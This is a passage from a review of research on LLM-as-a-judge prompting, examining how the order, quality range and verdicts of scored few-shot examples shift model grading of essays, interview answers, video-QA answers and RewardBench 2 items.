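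*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) directly tested the effect of example order on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. The essays came from Austrian school-leaving exams in German, where 1 is the best grade and 5 is a fail. The model guessed the grade of each example and was told the correct one before seeing the next. It graded too harshly when the five examples ran from best to worst and too generously when they ran from worst to best, which fits recency bias.

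Kubesch and colleagues also tried the orders 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 and 1, 5, 3, hoping to balance out the skew. These did worse on both good and bad texts. That may be recency bias again, since both orders end on a 3 and a pull toward the middle would make scores for those texts less accurate. They kept the best-to-worst order because it was the most stable in their trials. The evidence is thin because they gave no figures for the effects of order and most of their results come from single runs. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) likewise found that Llama models leaned heavily toward the last example's score once the prompt had four or more examples.

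Order can also change the rankings without changing the average score. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 graduate students' reading reports in a single long conversation, so each graded report became a kind of example for the next. Grok graded the reports once in alphabetical order of file name and once in reverse. The scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (p = 0.151), but the rankings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect consistency. When Grok graded each report separately, with no history, the correlation between repeated runs was at least 0.67.

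Alphabetical order is unrelated to quality, so there was no reason to expect one direction to be harsher, but each report's position still mattered.

### Do current models still show the effect?

The grades given to examples still influence newer judges. In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026), a model rated transcripts of autism assessments using examples that clinicians had scored. Corrupting the examples' scores changed about a third of its ratings, and more of them moved toward the corrupted scores than chance would explain. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 55 physics essays. Scored examples brought the distribution of the models' marks much closer to that of the human marks, but the models still couldn't rank the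 essays as the human markers did. Neither paper tested the effect of the examples' order.

The evidence on how example order affects recent commercial models comes mostly from tasks other than grading, and the results are mixed. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano was one of the few models for which reordering the examples mattered more than replacing them. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered the examples given to Gemini Pro and Flash models. At most 0.5% of the results on school maths problems flipped, compared with 32% to 54% on programming tasks. The paper's explanation is that maths problems have one right answer, while programs can be correct in many ways. Essay grading also leaves room for judgment, so order may affect it more like programming than maths, but that is a guess.

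How much order matters also depends on the number of examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that order influenced yes-or-no classification most when the prompt contained very few examples, and that its influence became marginal as the number grew. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that adding more examples with worked reasoning made order matter more. A judge prompt that explains each example's grade may be more like the reasoning case.

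*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also offers some evidence about why a model might show little recency bias overall. It found that in small open models, the internal components that read the examples favour late ones, while other components, which it calls "brakes", cancel this preference. With twelve examples, reordering them made no difference on average. So a model can look neutral because two tendencies offset each other, and they may not do so for every prompt.

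These results suggest that a current judge shouldn't be assumed by default to shift its scores strongly and uniformly toward the last example's grade, as GPT-3.5 did. But they don't justify ignoring the order of examples, especially when there are only three to five.

### Randomising, rotating and averaging

The simplest remedy is to reshuffle the examples for every essay. This stops one grade from always coming last, but each essay is still scored with only one order. In the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with one example of each grade, putting the high example last raises the score by about 0.13 points relative to the average over all orders. Putting the medium one last raises it by 0.01, and putting the low one last lowers it by 0.14. Shuffling makes these errors cancel out over a large class, but two pupils with identical essays could still get different scores.

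With a fixed order, the judge sees the same last example before scoring every essay. If that example shifts all the scores equally, moving the pass mark is enough to correct for it. Shuffling the examples for each essay is therefore not obviously fairer, unless the judge scores each essay several times and the scores are averaged.

Averaging over random orders reduces the error slowly. In the same example, the standard deviation caused by the last grade is about 0.11 points with one order and 0.065 with the mean of three. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) varied the examples as well as their order. When a model scored the same article five times, it usually saw five different combinations, each with one article at every quality level. Averaging those scores also reduces some of the influence of particular examples.

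Rotating the examples uses the calls more efficiently than ordering them at random. Starting from high-medium-low, moving the first example to the end gives medium-low-high, and repeating the move gives low-high-medium. Across the three orders, each example comes first, second and last once. If only the last grade matters, the mean of the three scores has no recency bias, whereas three random orders could all end on the same grade.

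Rotating three examples covers only three of their six possible orders, and the other three put different examples next to each other. *Set-LLM* (2025) points out that a vote over rotations may give different answers for different starting orders. Only averaging over all the orders guarantees the same answer, as *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) explains for the related problem of ordering answer options. This is practical with three examples, but five have 120 orders and eight have 40,320.

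Another method, Batch-ICL, avoids the problem by giving each example its own one-example prompt and combining the shifts in the model's label probabilities. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that Batch-ICL's developers tested it only on classification. Using it for grading is risky because PaLM-2 began repeating the number 79 when its prompt contained a single scored example. The judge would also never see a weak and a strong essay together, and showing it both is the main reason for using a mixed set.

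None of these methods makes the judge more accurate by itself. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that sampling many orders and selections of examples may make results more robust, but did not improve performance over random sampling. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores of the same essay made the scores more stable but no more accurate. Reordering the examples can change which grade comes last only if the set contains more than one grade, so it can't balance a set of only excellent essays.

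Graders with enough human-graded work can also search for a good fixed order. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on a development set, a batch of labeled items kept apart from the test. For classification, the best of 16 to 32 orders achieved over 98% of the accuracy of the best order chosen with the test answers, and about 250 development items were enough. But when they transferred the best order between two sets of maths problems, it did no better than an average random order. A grader would probably have to repeat the search for each new kind of essay, and Yoshida's results suggest repeating it for each new model version too.

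## Interview scoring with only strong, only weak, or balanced examples

Yoshida's regression adds up the effects of single examples, so it can't show whether seeing several quality levels together helps a judge. Ryan Huynh, Frank Guerin and Alison Callwood of the University of Surrey tested this more directly on admissions interviews. Their paper, *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, gives separate results for only strong examples, only weak ones, and various mixtures.

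In a multiple mini-interview, applicants answer a series of short scenario questions. Universities use the format to assess qualities such as empathy and ethical judgment. The Surrey data consisted of 1,001 transcribed responses from healthcare course applicants to four questions. Human assessors scored the responses from 1 to 7 on nine criteria. The applicants had already passed a first screening, so few did badly, and 85% of the ratings were a 4, 5 or 6.

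The judges were three sizes of Meta's open Llama model, and all tended to score too high. Huynh and colleagues took examples from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the training data and called them low, medium and high. These labels are relative to the other answers in that data. Question 3, for example, asks how the applicant would respond to a grieving friend who has left a gathering in anger. The human scores for it had a mean of 5.19 and a standard deviation of about 1. If they were roughly normally distributed, the 5th percentile was about 3.5 and the 95th about 6.9. A "low" example was therefore probably a 3 or a 4, which is weak for this group but close to the middle of the scale.

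### One-sided and mixed sets

The detailed results are for Question 3 and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, which gave all nine scores in response to a single prompt. Without examples, its QWK was 0.215. The table shows its QWK with three examples. For each mixed set, it also shows the average QWK of the uniform sets, weighted by the number of examples of each quality in the mixed set. For two low examples and one medium one, this average is (2 × 0.329 + 0.299)/3, or 0.319. If variety had no effect of its own, the QWKs of the mixed sets should be close to these averages.

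| Three examples | QWK | Weighted average of uniform sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low, low | 0.329 | | |
| Medium, medium, medium | 0.299 | | |
| High, high, high | 0.280 | | |
| Low, medium, high | 0.363 | 0.303 | +0.060 |
| Low, low, medium | 0.336 | 0.319 | +0.017 |
| Low, medium, medium | 0.332 | 0.309 | +0.023 |
| Low, low, high | 0.325 | 0.313 | +0.012 |
| Low, high, high | 0.313 | 0.296 | +0.017 |
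| Medium, medium, high | 0.309 | 0.293 | +0.016 |
| Medium, high, high | 0.298 | 0.286 | +0.012 |

All seven mixed sets beat the weighted average, and the balanced set of low, medium and high beat it by the most. This is some evidence that variety itself helps. But the seven comparisons aren't independent, because they all rely on the same three uniform sets. If those three scored a little low by chance, every mixed set would look better by comparison.

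The set with only high examples was the worst of the ten, though it still did better than no examples. The set of three low examples beat four of the seven mixed sets, including both that combined low and high examples without a medium one, so mixing strong and weak examples was not enough to do better than weak examples alone.

The balanced set's lead may also be partly luck. It was the best of 24 configurations, and the highest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. The paper gives no confidence intervals. By mean squared error, the average squared difference from the human scores, the balanced set only tied with a set of three medium examples, at 1.17.

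That error is also large in absolute terms. The human scores on Question 3 had a variance of about 1.02, so giving every applicant the average score would have produced a mean squared error of about 1.02. The QWK would have been 0, because identical scores don't distinguish between applicants. Llama's scores did distinguish between applicants to some extent, but they were still poor.

### Defining the scale or correcting a generous judge

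Huynh and colleagues attribute the failure of the high-only set to examples that reinforced the model's tendency to overestimate. The low-only set failed, they argue, because it did not define the top of the scale, which left the model unable to recognise the better responses. They conclude that a balanced set is essential because it gives the judge reference points across the range.

The claim about high examples fits the figures well. QWK was lowest when all the examples in the prompt were high, whether there were one, two, three or four.

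The results support the claim about low examples less well. Adding a high example to two low ones raised QWK from 0.316 to 0.325, less than adding a third low one (0.329) or a medium one (0.336). If two low examples leave the top of the scale undefined, the high one should have helped most. A high example made a clear difference only when the set already contained a low and a medium one, raising QWK from 0.310 to 0.363.

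A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that the judge was too generous and low-scored examples pull scores down. The low numbers alone could do this, without the examples teaching the judge anything about weak answers, and nobody swapped the scores to check. The paper also doesn't give the judge's average score with each set of examples, so the figures don't show how much of the overestimation any set removed.

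The two explanations lead to different advice. If examples mainly define the scale, every judge needs both weak and strong ones. If they mainly correct a bias, a generous judge needs weak examples and a harsh one needs strong examples, as Yoshida's results with GPT-3.5 also suggested. The unusually good result for low, medium and high examples together is the best reason to think that examples do more than correct a bias.

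### More than three examples

Adding a second low example to the balanced set lowered its QWK from 0.363 to 0.329. Huynh and colleagues attributed this to recency bias and concluded that three examples was the practical limit. They also found a decline with five examples but published no figures.

Scoring got worse in the uniform sets as well as the mixed one. Going from three examples to four lowered QWK from 0.329 to 0.274 for low examples, from 0.299 to 0.250 for medium ones and from 0.280 to 0.212 for high ones, the last of which is slightly worse than with no examples. Recency bias could explain the decline in the mixed set but not in the uniform sets, because their last example was at the same level as the others. The length of the prompt may have contributed, since the average response to this question was 460 words long.

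Other tasks don't have the same limit. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) reports results for two, four, six, eight and ten examples, always half positive and half negative. Ten gave the best agreement with human grades. The examples were short answers to biology questions, so ten may take up less room than three or four interview transcripts.

### Similar answers instead of fixed ones

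Huynh and colleagues also tried retrieval, which searches the training data for examples similar to each response. They tested three versions on Question 3.

The simplest version showed the judge the three most similar responses and reached a QWK of 0.292, between the results for three high and three medium examples. Most applicants had scored well, so the retrieved responses usually covered too narrow a range of scores. Adding the most similar response to the fixed low, medium and high examples gave 0.305.

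The best version replaced one of the three fixed examples with the most similar response. If that response had a high score, it replaced the high example, and the low and medium ones stayed. This version reached 0.329, still below the fixed set's 0.363.

In this task, similar content is a poor sign of similar quality. When the team grouped sentences by meaning in an earlier experiment, moving toward the grieving friend ended up in the same group as walking away, though an assessor of empathy would score the two very differently.

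Results were closer on the Austrian exam essays. With no examples, Llama 3.3 70B had a QWK of 0.29 for the final grade. Adding a fixed set of the best, an average and the worst essay to the prompt raised this to 0.46, while retrieving only the most similar essay raised it to 0.48. Kubesch and colleagues doubt the 0.48 because it came from a single run and the same setup did less well on the separate parts of the grade. Still, the mixed set had no clear advantage over one well-matched example.

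### Scoring each criterion separately

The largest improvement in the Surrey paper came from splitting the work between several model calls. With this change, Huynh and colleagues reached a QWK of 0.533 on Question 3, which is 0.170 above the best single prompt. Replacing three high examples with a balanced set had raised QWK by 0.083, and replacing three low ones had raised it by 0.034.

In the new setup, one call cleaned up the transcript by removing filler words, repetition and small transcription errors. Nine more calls then scored one criterion each. Each scoring call had its own low, medium and high examples, which the team picked by their scores on that criterion, and the prompt now described the points of the scale. The best-performing method therefore included balanced examples, but they can't explain the jump because the earlier prompt had them too.

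The paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes for prompting, but it does separate two of them for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On raw transcripts, training a separate model for each criterion gave a lower QWK than training one model for all nine (0.170 against 0.247). On cleaned transcripts, separate models gave a higher QWK (0.316 against 0.257). If prompting works the same way, much of the benefit of scoring the criteria separately may depend on clean transcripts.

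The team then ran the full method with four newer models on all four questions. Llama 4 Maverick had an average QWK of 0.621 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.618, well ahead of DeepSeek Reasoner at 0.466 and GPT-5 at 0.432. All four received balanced examples and none was tested with a top-only set, so these results can't show whether the newer models needed balanced examples.

A further test with Llama 4 Maverick has the same limitation. Removing the low, medium and high examples lowered QWK from 0.638 to 0.508 on one set of school essays and from 0.663 to 0.503 on another. The examples helped this model, but three strong ones might have helped too. The published comparison of strong, weak and balanced sets covers only one model and one interview question.

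### Examples from across the scale

Several other researchers gave judges examples from across the scale, usually without testing sets of only strong or only weak examples. An early paper, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. It graded school essays much more harshly than human raters did, giving an average of 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the human average was about 4.26.

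One low-scoring and one high-scoring example raised the model's correlation with the first human rater from 0.36 to 0.65 on 100 of these essays. On 200 essays from another task, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.50. A uniform rise in scores would have left the correlation unchanged, so the examples must have done more than raise every score equally. The model gave most essays the lowest scores without examples, and the examples may have helped it tell those essays apart.

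Kundu and Barbosa didn't try two high examples or two low ones, so their results don't show whether the mix caused the gain. They also sampled equal numbers of essays at each score level they included, which tends to raise correlations. When they used all 1,783 essays from the first task without examples, the correlation was only 0.23.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing a judge examples of every score makes it use the whole scale. Models scored the Clock Drawing Test, in which patients draw a clock showing 11:10 and clinicians look for signs of cognitive impairment. Scores run from 0, for a drawing that isn't recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The test set had 597 drawings, with about 100 at each score.

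Without examples, GPT-5 often avoided both ends of the scale, although its prompt described all six scores in words. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It did use the top score, though, giving a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues call this avoidance of extreme scores a central tendency effect, and also found it in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

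They then added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score. GPT-5's mean error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points. The model scored 52% of the best drawings correctly, up from 22%, but only 41% of the worst, up from 35%. The remaining errors on the worst drawings matter most in practice because a score that is too high can hide a patient's impairment.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models and not caused by the prompt. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since the only other change they tried was removing the medical terms, which made the scores worse. But their results show that a judge shown five examples of the lowest score can still avoid giving it. They didn't test 30 drawings from only one part of the scale, so the improvement may not come from covering the whole scale. The examples and the test set were also both spread evenly across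 the scores, an advantage that a grader with mostly average work wouldn't have.

Weak examples don't always lower a judge's scores. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi considered three sets of examples for a scale from one to four stars. A one-star and a four-star article would show the range but wouldn't help with the common choice between three and four stars. A three-star and a four-star article would help with that choice, but the judge would have no example of the rare weak papers to help find them. They therefore used one article at each level.

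Thelwall and Mohammadi thought these examples might lead to more low scores, since the models had never given one star and rarely gave two. However, the average score did not tend to fall. The examples did bring the ranking of articles closer to Thelwall's own scores in six of ten cases, but this improvement may have little to do with quality levels. The examples varied between the five runs behind each average, and that variety may have helped by producing a wider range of scores.

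Adding examples to cover every grade can even make scoring worse. With the guess-first prompts that Kubesch and colleagues used to test example order, the best, average and worst essays gave a QWK of 0.40 for the final grade. Five essays, one for each grade, gave 0.25, below the 0.29 without examples. The extra essays worsened scoring mainly on the longer of the two exam tasks and improved it on the shorter one, so length may be the problem here too.

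### When a strong example beats a weak one

Few researchers besides the Surrey team have compared strong examples directly with weak ones. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) compared them for a judge that scores four candidate answers to the same query, and *Which is better?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared them for news summaries. The summary experiment had the opposite result to Surrey's, but it used small open models that are now old.

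Kim and colleagues gave each judge either no example, one of the best summaries with a score of 5, or one of the worst with a score of 1. They measured agreement with human scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of items two raters put in the same order. For Orca-13B, the larger of their two main models, tau was 0.447 with no example, 0.409 with a best one and 0.369 with a worst one. For Orca-7B, it was 0.347, 0.285 and 0.176. Adding an explanation of the example's score didn't change this order. An example helped only when Orca-13B also had to explain its own scores and was given a best summary, which raised tau from 0.422 to 0.433.

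The judges gave higher scores when they were shown the best examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that this bias may come from the skew in the human scores, most of which were between 3 and 5. But skew can't fully explain why the best examples worked better than the worst ones, because the interview scores were also mostly high and the low examples worked better there.

The difference may come partly from the measures. QWK penalises a judge that is uniformly too generous, even if its ranking is perfect, while Kendall's tau considers only the ranking. A low-scoring example that lowered a generous judge's scores without changing their order would therefore improve the Surrey results and leave the summary results unchanged.

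The weak examples also differed in how weak they were. The worst example summaries had the lowest possible score, which few of the summaries being judged deserved. Surrey's low examples came from the 5th percentile, probably a 3 or a 4 out of 7, and many applicants had scores not far above that. A weak example may be more useful when it comes from the lower part of the range being judged than when it comes from the bottom of the scale.

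## A yes/no judge shown mostly acceptances or mostly rejections

The interview results don't show how far each set of examples moved the judge's scores. When a judge can only accept or reject, the shift is easy to see as the gap between its acceptance rate and the human one. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured that gap using example sets that were mostly accepted, mostly rejected or balanced.

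The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and it checked answers to questions about videos. Another open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, wrote the answers from a few frames of each video. The judge had no access to the video, so it compared each answer with a reference answer and output Yes if the two matched directly or indirectly, and No otherwise. The questions came from two public datasets: NExT-QA, where many reference answers have several words, and MSVD-QA, where nearly all have one.

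In the main comparison, each prompt contained a set of four scored examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. One set had one Yes and three Nos, two sets had two of each, and one had three Yeses and one No. Two people labeled 200 answers from each collection without seeing the judge's verdicts. They disagreed on 58 of the 400, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled those. The judge scored the same sampled answers under every prompt, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge.

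The humans accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The table shows the judge's results. The paper gives kappa for the sets with three accepted examples, and the other values follow from its error counts.

| Collection | Accepted examples | Judge's acceptance rate | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.357 |
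| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.168 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.301 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.195 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.340 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.211 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.354 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.209 |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. When three were rejections, the judge's rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate on both. If the rejections had lowered the rate as much as the acceptances raised it, the NExT-QA rate would have been about 27%.

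The acceptance rate also did not rise steadily with the share of accepted examples. Across the four sets, the two correlate at 0.76 on NExT-QA and 0.79 on MSVD-QA, but these positive correlations come entirely from the acceptance-heavy set. Without it, the correlations are −0.99 and −0.06, and the −0.99 reflects a difference of only five or six answers in 200.

### Different errors, not more of them

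With the acceptance-heavy set, the judge made 73 errors on NExT-QA and 65 on MSVD-QA. With the other sets, it made 63 to 82 on NExT-QA and 59 to 74 on MSVD-QA, so the share of correct verdicts alone would not have revealed a problem. Kappa would have revealed little more, because on both collections it was close to its value with the balanced set that performed worse. But the kind of error changed. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted 106 of the 113 answers that the humans accepted, but rejected only 21 of the 87 that they rejected.

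A judge could produce these numbers because it had become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, or because it had become more lenient with both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no decisions, separates the two. It measures sensitivity as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of bad answers that it accepts, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A judge that can't tell good from bad has a $d'$ of 0. From the published counts, $d'$ on NExT-QA was 0.84 with the acceptance-heavy set, 0.93 with the rejection-heavy one, and 0.43 and 0.78 with the balanced ones. On MSVD-QA it was 0.71, against 0.91, 0.56 and 0.95.

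So the judge was poor at the task throughout, and the accepted examples mostly moved its cutoff for saying yes. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in film reviews, and calibration methods for label bias try to correct this kind of error. Ahmad and colleagues recommend such methods but did not test them.

A moved cutoff is a serious problem when the acceptance rate itself is the result. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82.2% of the answers with the acceptance-heavy examples and an average of 55.4% with the other three sets. If researchers published these rates as the video model's accuracy, the 27-point difference would look like an improvement but have little to do with how well the model understood videos.

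### Why the effect might run in one direction

For each answer, the judge computes a logit for "Yes" and another for "No". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability, and the higher one decides the verdict. Call the difference between them the margin, $m$. The examples add a bias, $b$, and the judge accepts the answer if

$$m + b > 0$$

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that mostly accepted examples make $b$ positive and mostly rejected ones make it negative, which is ordinary majority-label bias. They also assume that the judge already leans toward Yes. Accepted examples add to that lean and turn many borderline rejections into acceptances. Rejected examples first have to cancel the lean, and three aren't enough to do so. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes a model's own preference for a label from the preference the prompt creates.

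This explanation depends on the judge's margins as well as its lean toward Yes. Suppose a judge accepts six answers, all with margins above 1.5, and rejects four, with margins of −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −2.5. A bias of +1 turns three rejections into acceptances and raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 90%, while a bias of −1 changes nothing. The effects differ because the rejections were narrow and the acceptances were not, which a lean toward Yes does not guarantee. If many of the accepted answers had margins just above zero, three rejected examples would have tipped them into rejection.

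Ahmad and colleagues present the mechanism as an interpretation. The margins between the judge's yes and no logits would show whether it is correct, but they did not record the logits. Their evidence that the judge leans toward acceptance is thin. They describe its acceptance rate as slightly above the human rate, but with balanced examples it was 1 to 2 points below the human rate in three of four cases and 2.5 points above it in the fourth.

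They also cite *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. On NExT-QA, the Llama judge had similar rates only with the acceptance-heavy set, accepting 94% of the good answers and rejecting 24% of the bad ones. With balanced examples, it rejected 54% to 62% of the bad ones. Jain and colleagues showed that some judges lean toward Yes, but they did not vary any examples, so they did not test whether this lean blocks the effect of rejected examples.

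Other judges lean the opposite way. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check answers to very hard exam questions against reference answers. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were false accepts. On questions where nearly all the judge designs agreed, this share ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If the proposed mechanism is right, GPT-5.5 should be vulnerable to mostly rejected examples instead, but nobody has tested this.

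The paper's longest prompts, which included 14 examples, some accepted and some rejected, lowered average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4% and barely changed accuracy. Those prompts also added strict rules, such as failing an answer for one critical error, so the examples may not have caused the drop in leniency.

*BiasICL* provides the clearest evidence that the effect can go in both directions. In GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples, so having few positive examples lowered it and having many raised it. These are older models and they were diagnosing medical images, but like a yes/no judge, they were giving binary verdicts.

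### One acceptance-heavy set

The inflation on both collections comes from the same four examples. Ahmad and colleagues drew all their sets from NExT-QA and reused them unchanged for MSVD-QA, so the second collection only tests them on new questions. The claim about rejection also rests on one set. Ordinary variation between sets probably doesn't explain the jump, though, since the acceptance rates for the two balanced sets differed by at most 4.5 points.

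The acceptance-heavy set also had a different mix of questions. Half of its examples were about the timing of events, while half of those in the other sets were about causes. Ahmad and colleagues think this difference is too small to matter, because accuracy varied by only about 9 points between question types. But that figure describes the questions being judged, and it doesn't limit how strongly an example of a given type can influence the verdict on another question.

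The team kept the order within each set fixed, so the effect of the number of accepted examples can't be separated from the effect of the last verdict. In GPT-3.5's essay scores, the last example mattered far more than the count.

The model that wrote the answers also saw the examples. Ahmad and colleagues argue that examples with long answers made the model's own answers longer on the full test sets, but this is hard to reconcile with the identical answers in the 200-item samples. The sample results are safer to rely on because only the judge can explain the change there.

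Finally, this result comes from one judge with 8 billion parameters. *Salamandra Technical Report* found weaker majority-label bias in larger models, so a current commercial judge may not show a jump of the same size.

### How much one draw can mislead

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the full test sets with a single example in the prompt, using five different draws. The video model's measured accuracy, which is the judge's acceptance rate, varied by 18 points on NExT-QA (from 53.1% to 71.2%) and by nearly 14 points on MSVD-QA.

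The best NExT-QA draw, which came from the team's pilot, beat the prompt without examples by 16.09 points. But the average gain over all five draws was 5.88 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). The 95% interval implied by the paper's figures runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14.

Results varied much less with sets of four examples. Excluding the acceptance-heavy set, they spanned only 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA. The 18-point spread therefore shows the risk of using a single example, which can't be balanced because it is either a Yes or a No.

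Some of the spread in acceptance rates is associated with the example's verdict. In the four draws the team compared this way, acceptance rates averaged 5.1 points higher with a Yes example than with a No example on NExT-QA, and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA. One of the Yes examples came from a set with the usual mix of question types and still produced a higher acceptance rate than both No examples, which supports the team's view that the verdicts caused the inflation.

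The same runs cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that examples can raise measured accuracy but not lower it. On MSVD-QA, the judge accepted 77.7% of answers with no examples and 65.0% with one of the rejected examples. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the examples caused the drop by changing the video model's answers, but the measured score is lower either way.

The accuracy of much stronger models also varies with which examples are drawn, even when the labels stay balanced. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models could tell real portraits from AI-generated ones. Every prompt had two real and two AI-generated examples, and only the choice of example portraits changed between draws. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 82.2% over five draws. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but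 fell to 84.5% on one draw. Across all the models, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once in six runs.

Some of that variation would occur even with the same examples, because models can answer an identical prompt differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.8% of its answers between two runs when the examples were new, compared with 1.5% when the prompt was repeated. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 11.4% and 9.1%, so most of its instability did not come from the examples. The set of judged portraits also changed slightly from draw to draw, which adds to the spread in accuracy. Averaging over several draws would reduce both kinds of variation.

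### How many rejected examples a set needs

An accepted example isn't necessarily excellent. In the video experiment, answers that matched the reference only indirectly also got a Yes, while a well-written answer got a No if its content was wrong. The acceptance-heavy set therefore contained mostly adequate answers and one failure, rather than only top answers, and the team did not try four accepted examples together. Rejected examples might not be weak either if the cutoff is high, since a selective journal turns away many good papers.

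The result applies most directly to prompts that print the verdict next to each example, which the peer-review prompt with the PNAS abstracts did not do. In the video experiment, one rejected example out of four did not prevent the inflation, two did, and three caused no visible harm. Adding a single weak example to a strong set may therefore achieve little. With a judge that reacts like this one, using too many rejected examples would be safer than using too few.

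*BiasICL* instead recommends matching the proportions in the material being judged. The MSVD-QA results fit that rule badly. Humans accepted 63.5% of those answers, which is much closer to three in four than to one in four, yet only the set with three accepted examples in four distorted the verdicts. But both collections had acceptance rates near half, so we can't tell from them what balanced examples do when nearly everything deserves the same verdict.

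Balanced examples don't guarantee the right acceptance rate. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used balanced examples to detect criminal insults in German tweets, about 13% of which contained one. All four of their open models flagged too many tweets, and even in the best setup fewer than half of the flagged tweets were criminal. In the portrait experiment, with two examples of each kind, Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of the real photographs AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick missed 91% of the portraits made with ChatGPT.

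The number of rejected examples therefore has to depend on which errors the judge makes, as the interview results also suggested. A judge whose errors are mostly false accepts needs more rejected examples than one that already rejects too much.

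## One good example, one bad example, or both on RewardBench 2

The interview and news-summary experiments gave conflicting results on whether a strong or a weak example helps a judge more, and neither compared the two on a recent commercial model. Lail (2026) made this comparison with GPT-5.4 in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*.

RewardBench 2 is a public benchmark for judges in which each question has four answers, one of them correct. Lail used 1,753 questions in five categories: factual accuracy, relevance to the question, mathematics, following precise formatting instructions, and refusing harmful requests. In a separate call for each answer, the judge wrote a short explanation and then gave a score from 1 to 10. It got a question right only if the correct answer scored higher than each of the others, so a tie for first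 place counted as an error. Random guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time.

For each question, Lail picked another question from the same category at random and added it to the prompt with an answer and a score. The good example used a correct answer and the bad example a wrong one. A third variant included both, and a fourth, meant as a control, took its example from a different category. Because the example changed from question to question, the results average over many examples, whereas those of the video experiment could depend on a lucky or unlucky choice.

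GPT-5.4 itself scored the example in a single call, so the score gave the judge no outside information about the scale. If GPT-5.4 is too generous, the scores on its examples are too generous as well. A "bad" example could also have a high score. Without examples, the judge failed on 28% of the questions, and on each of those at least one wrong answer scored at least as high as the correct one.

Lail works for Composo AI, which has a commercial interest in evaluation tools. But the finding that examples add little doesn't obviously serve that interest, and Lail published the code and raw data.

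### Small gains from one example

The table shows accuracy with one score per answer and with the mean of eight scores. Cost is for a single score, relative to the prompt without an example.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score | Accuracy, mean of eight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.0 |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| Bad | 73.8% | 81.7% | 1.5 |
| Good and bad | 72.8% | 81.5% | 1.9 |
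| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% | 1.5 |

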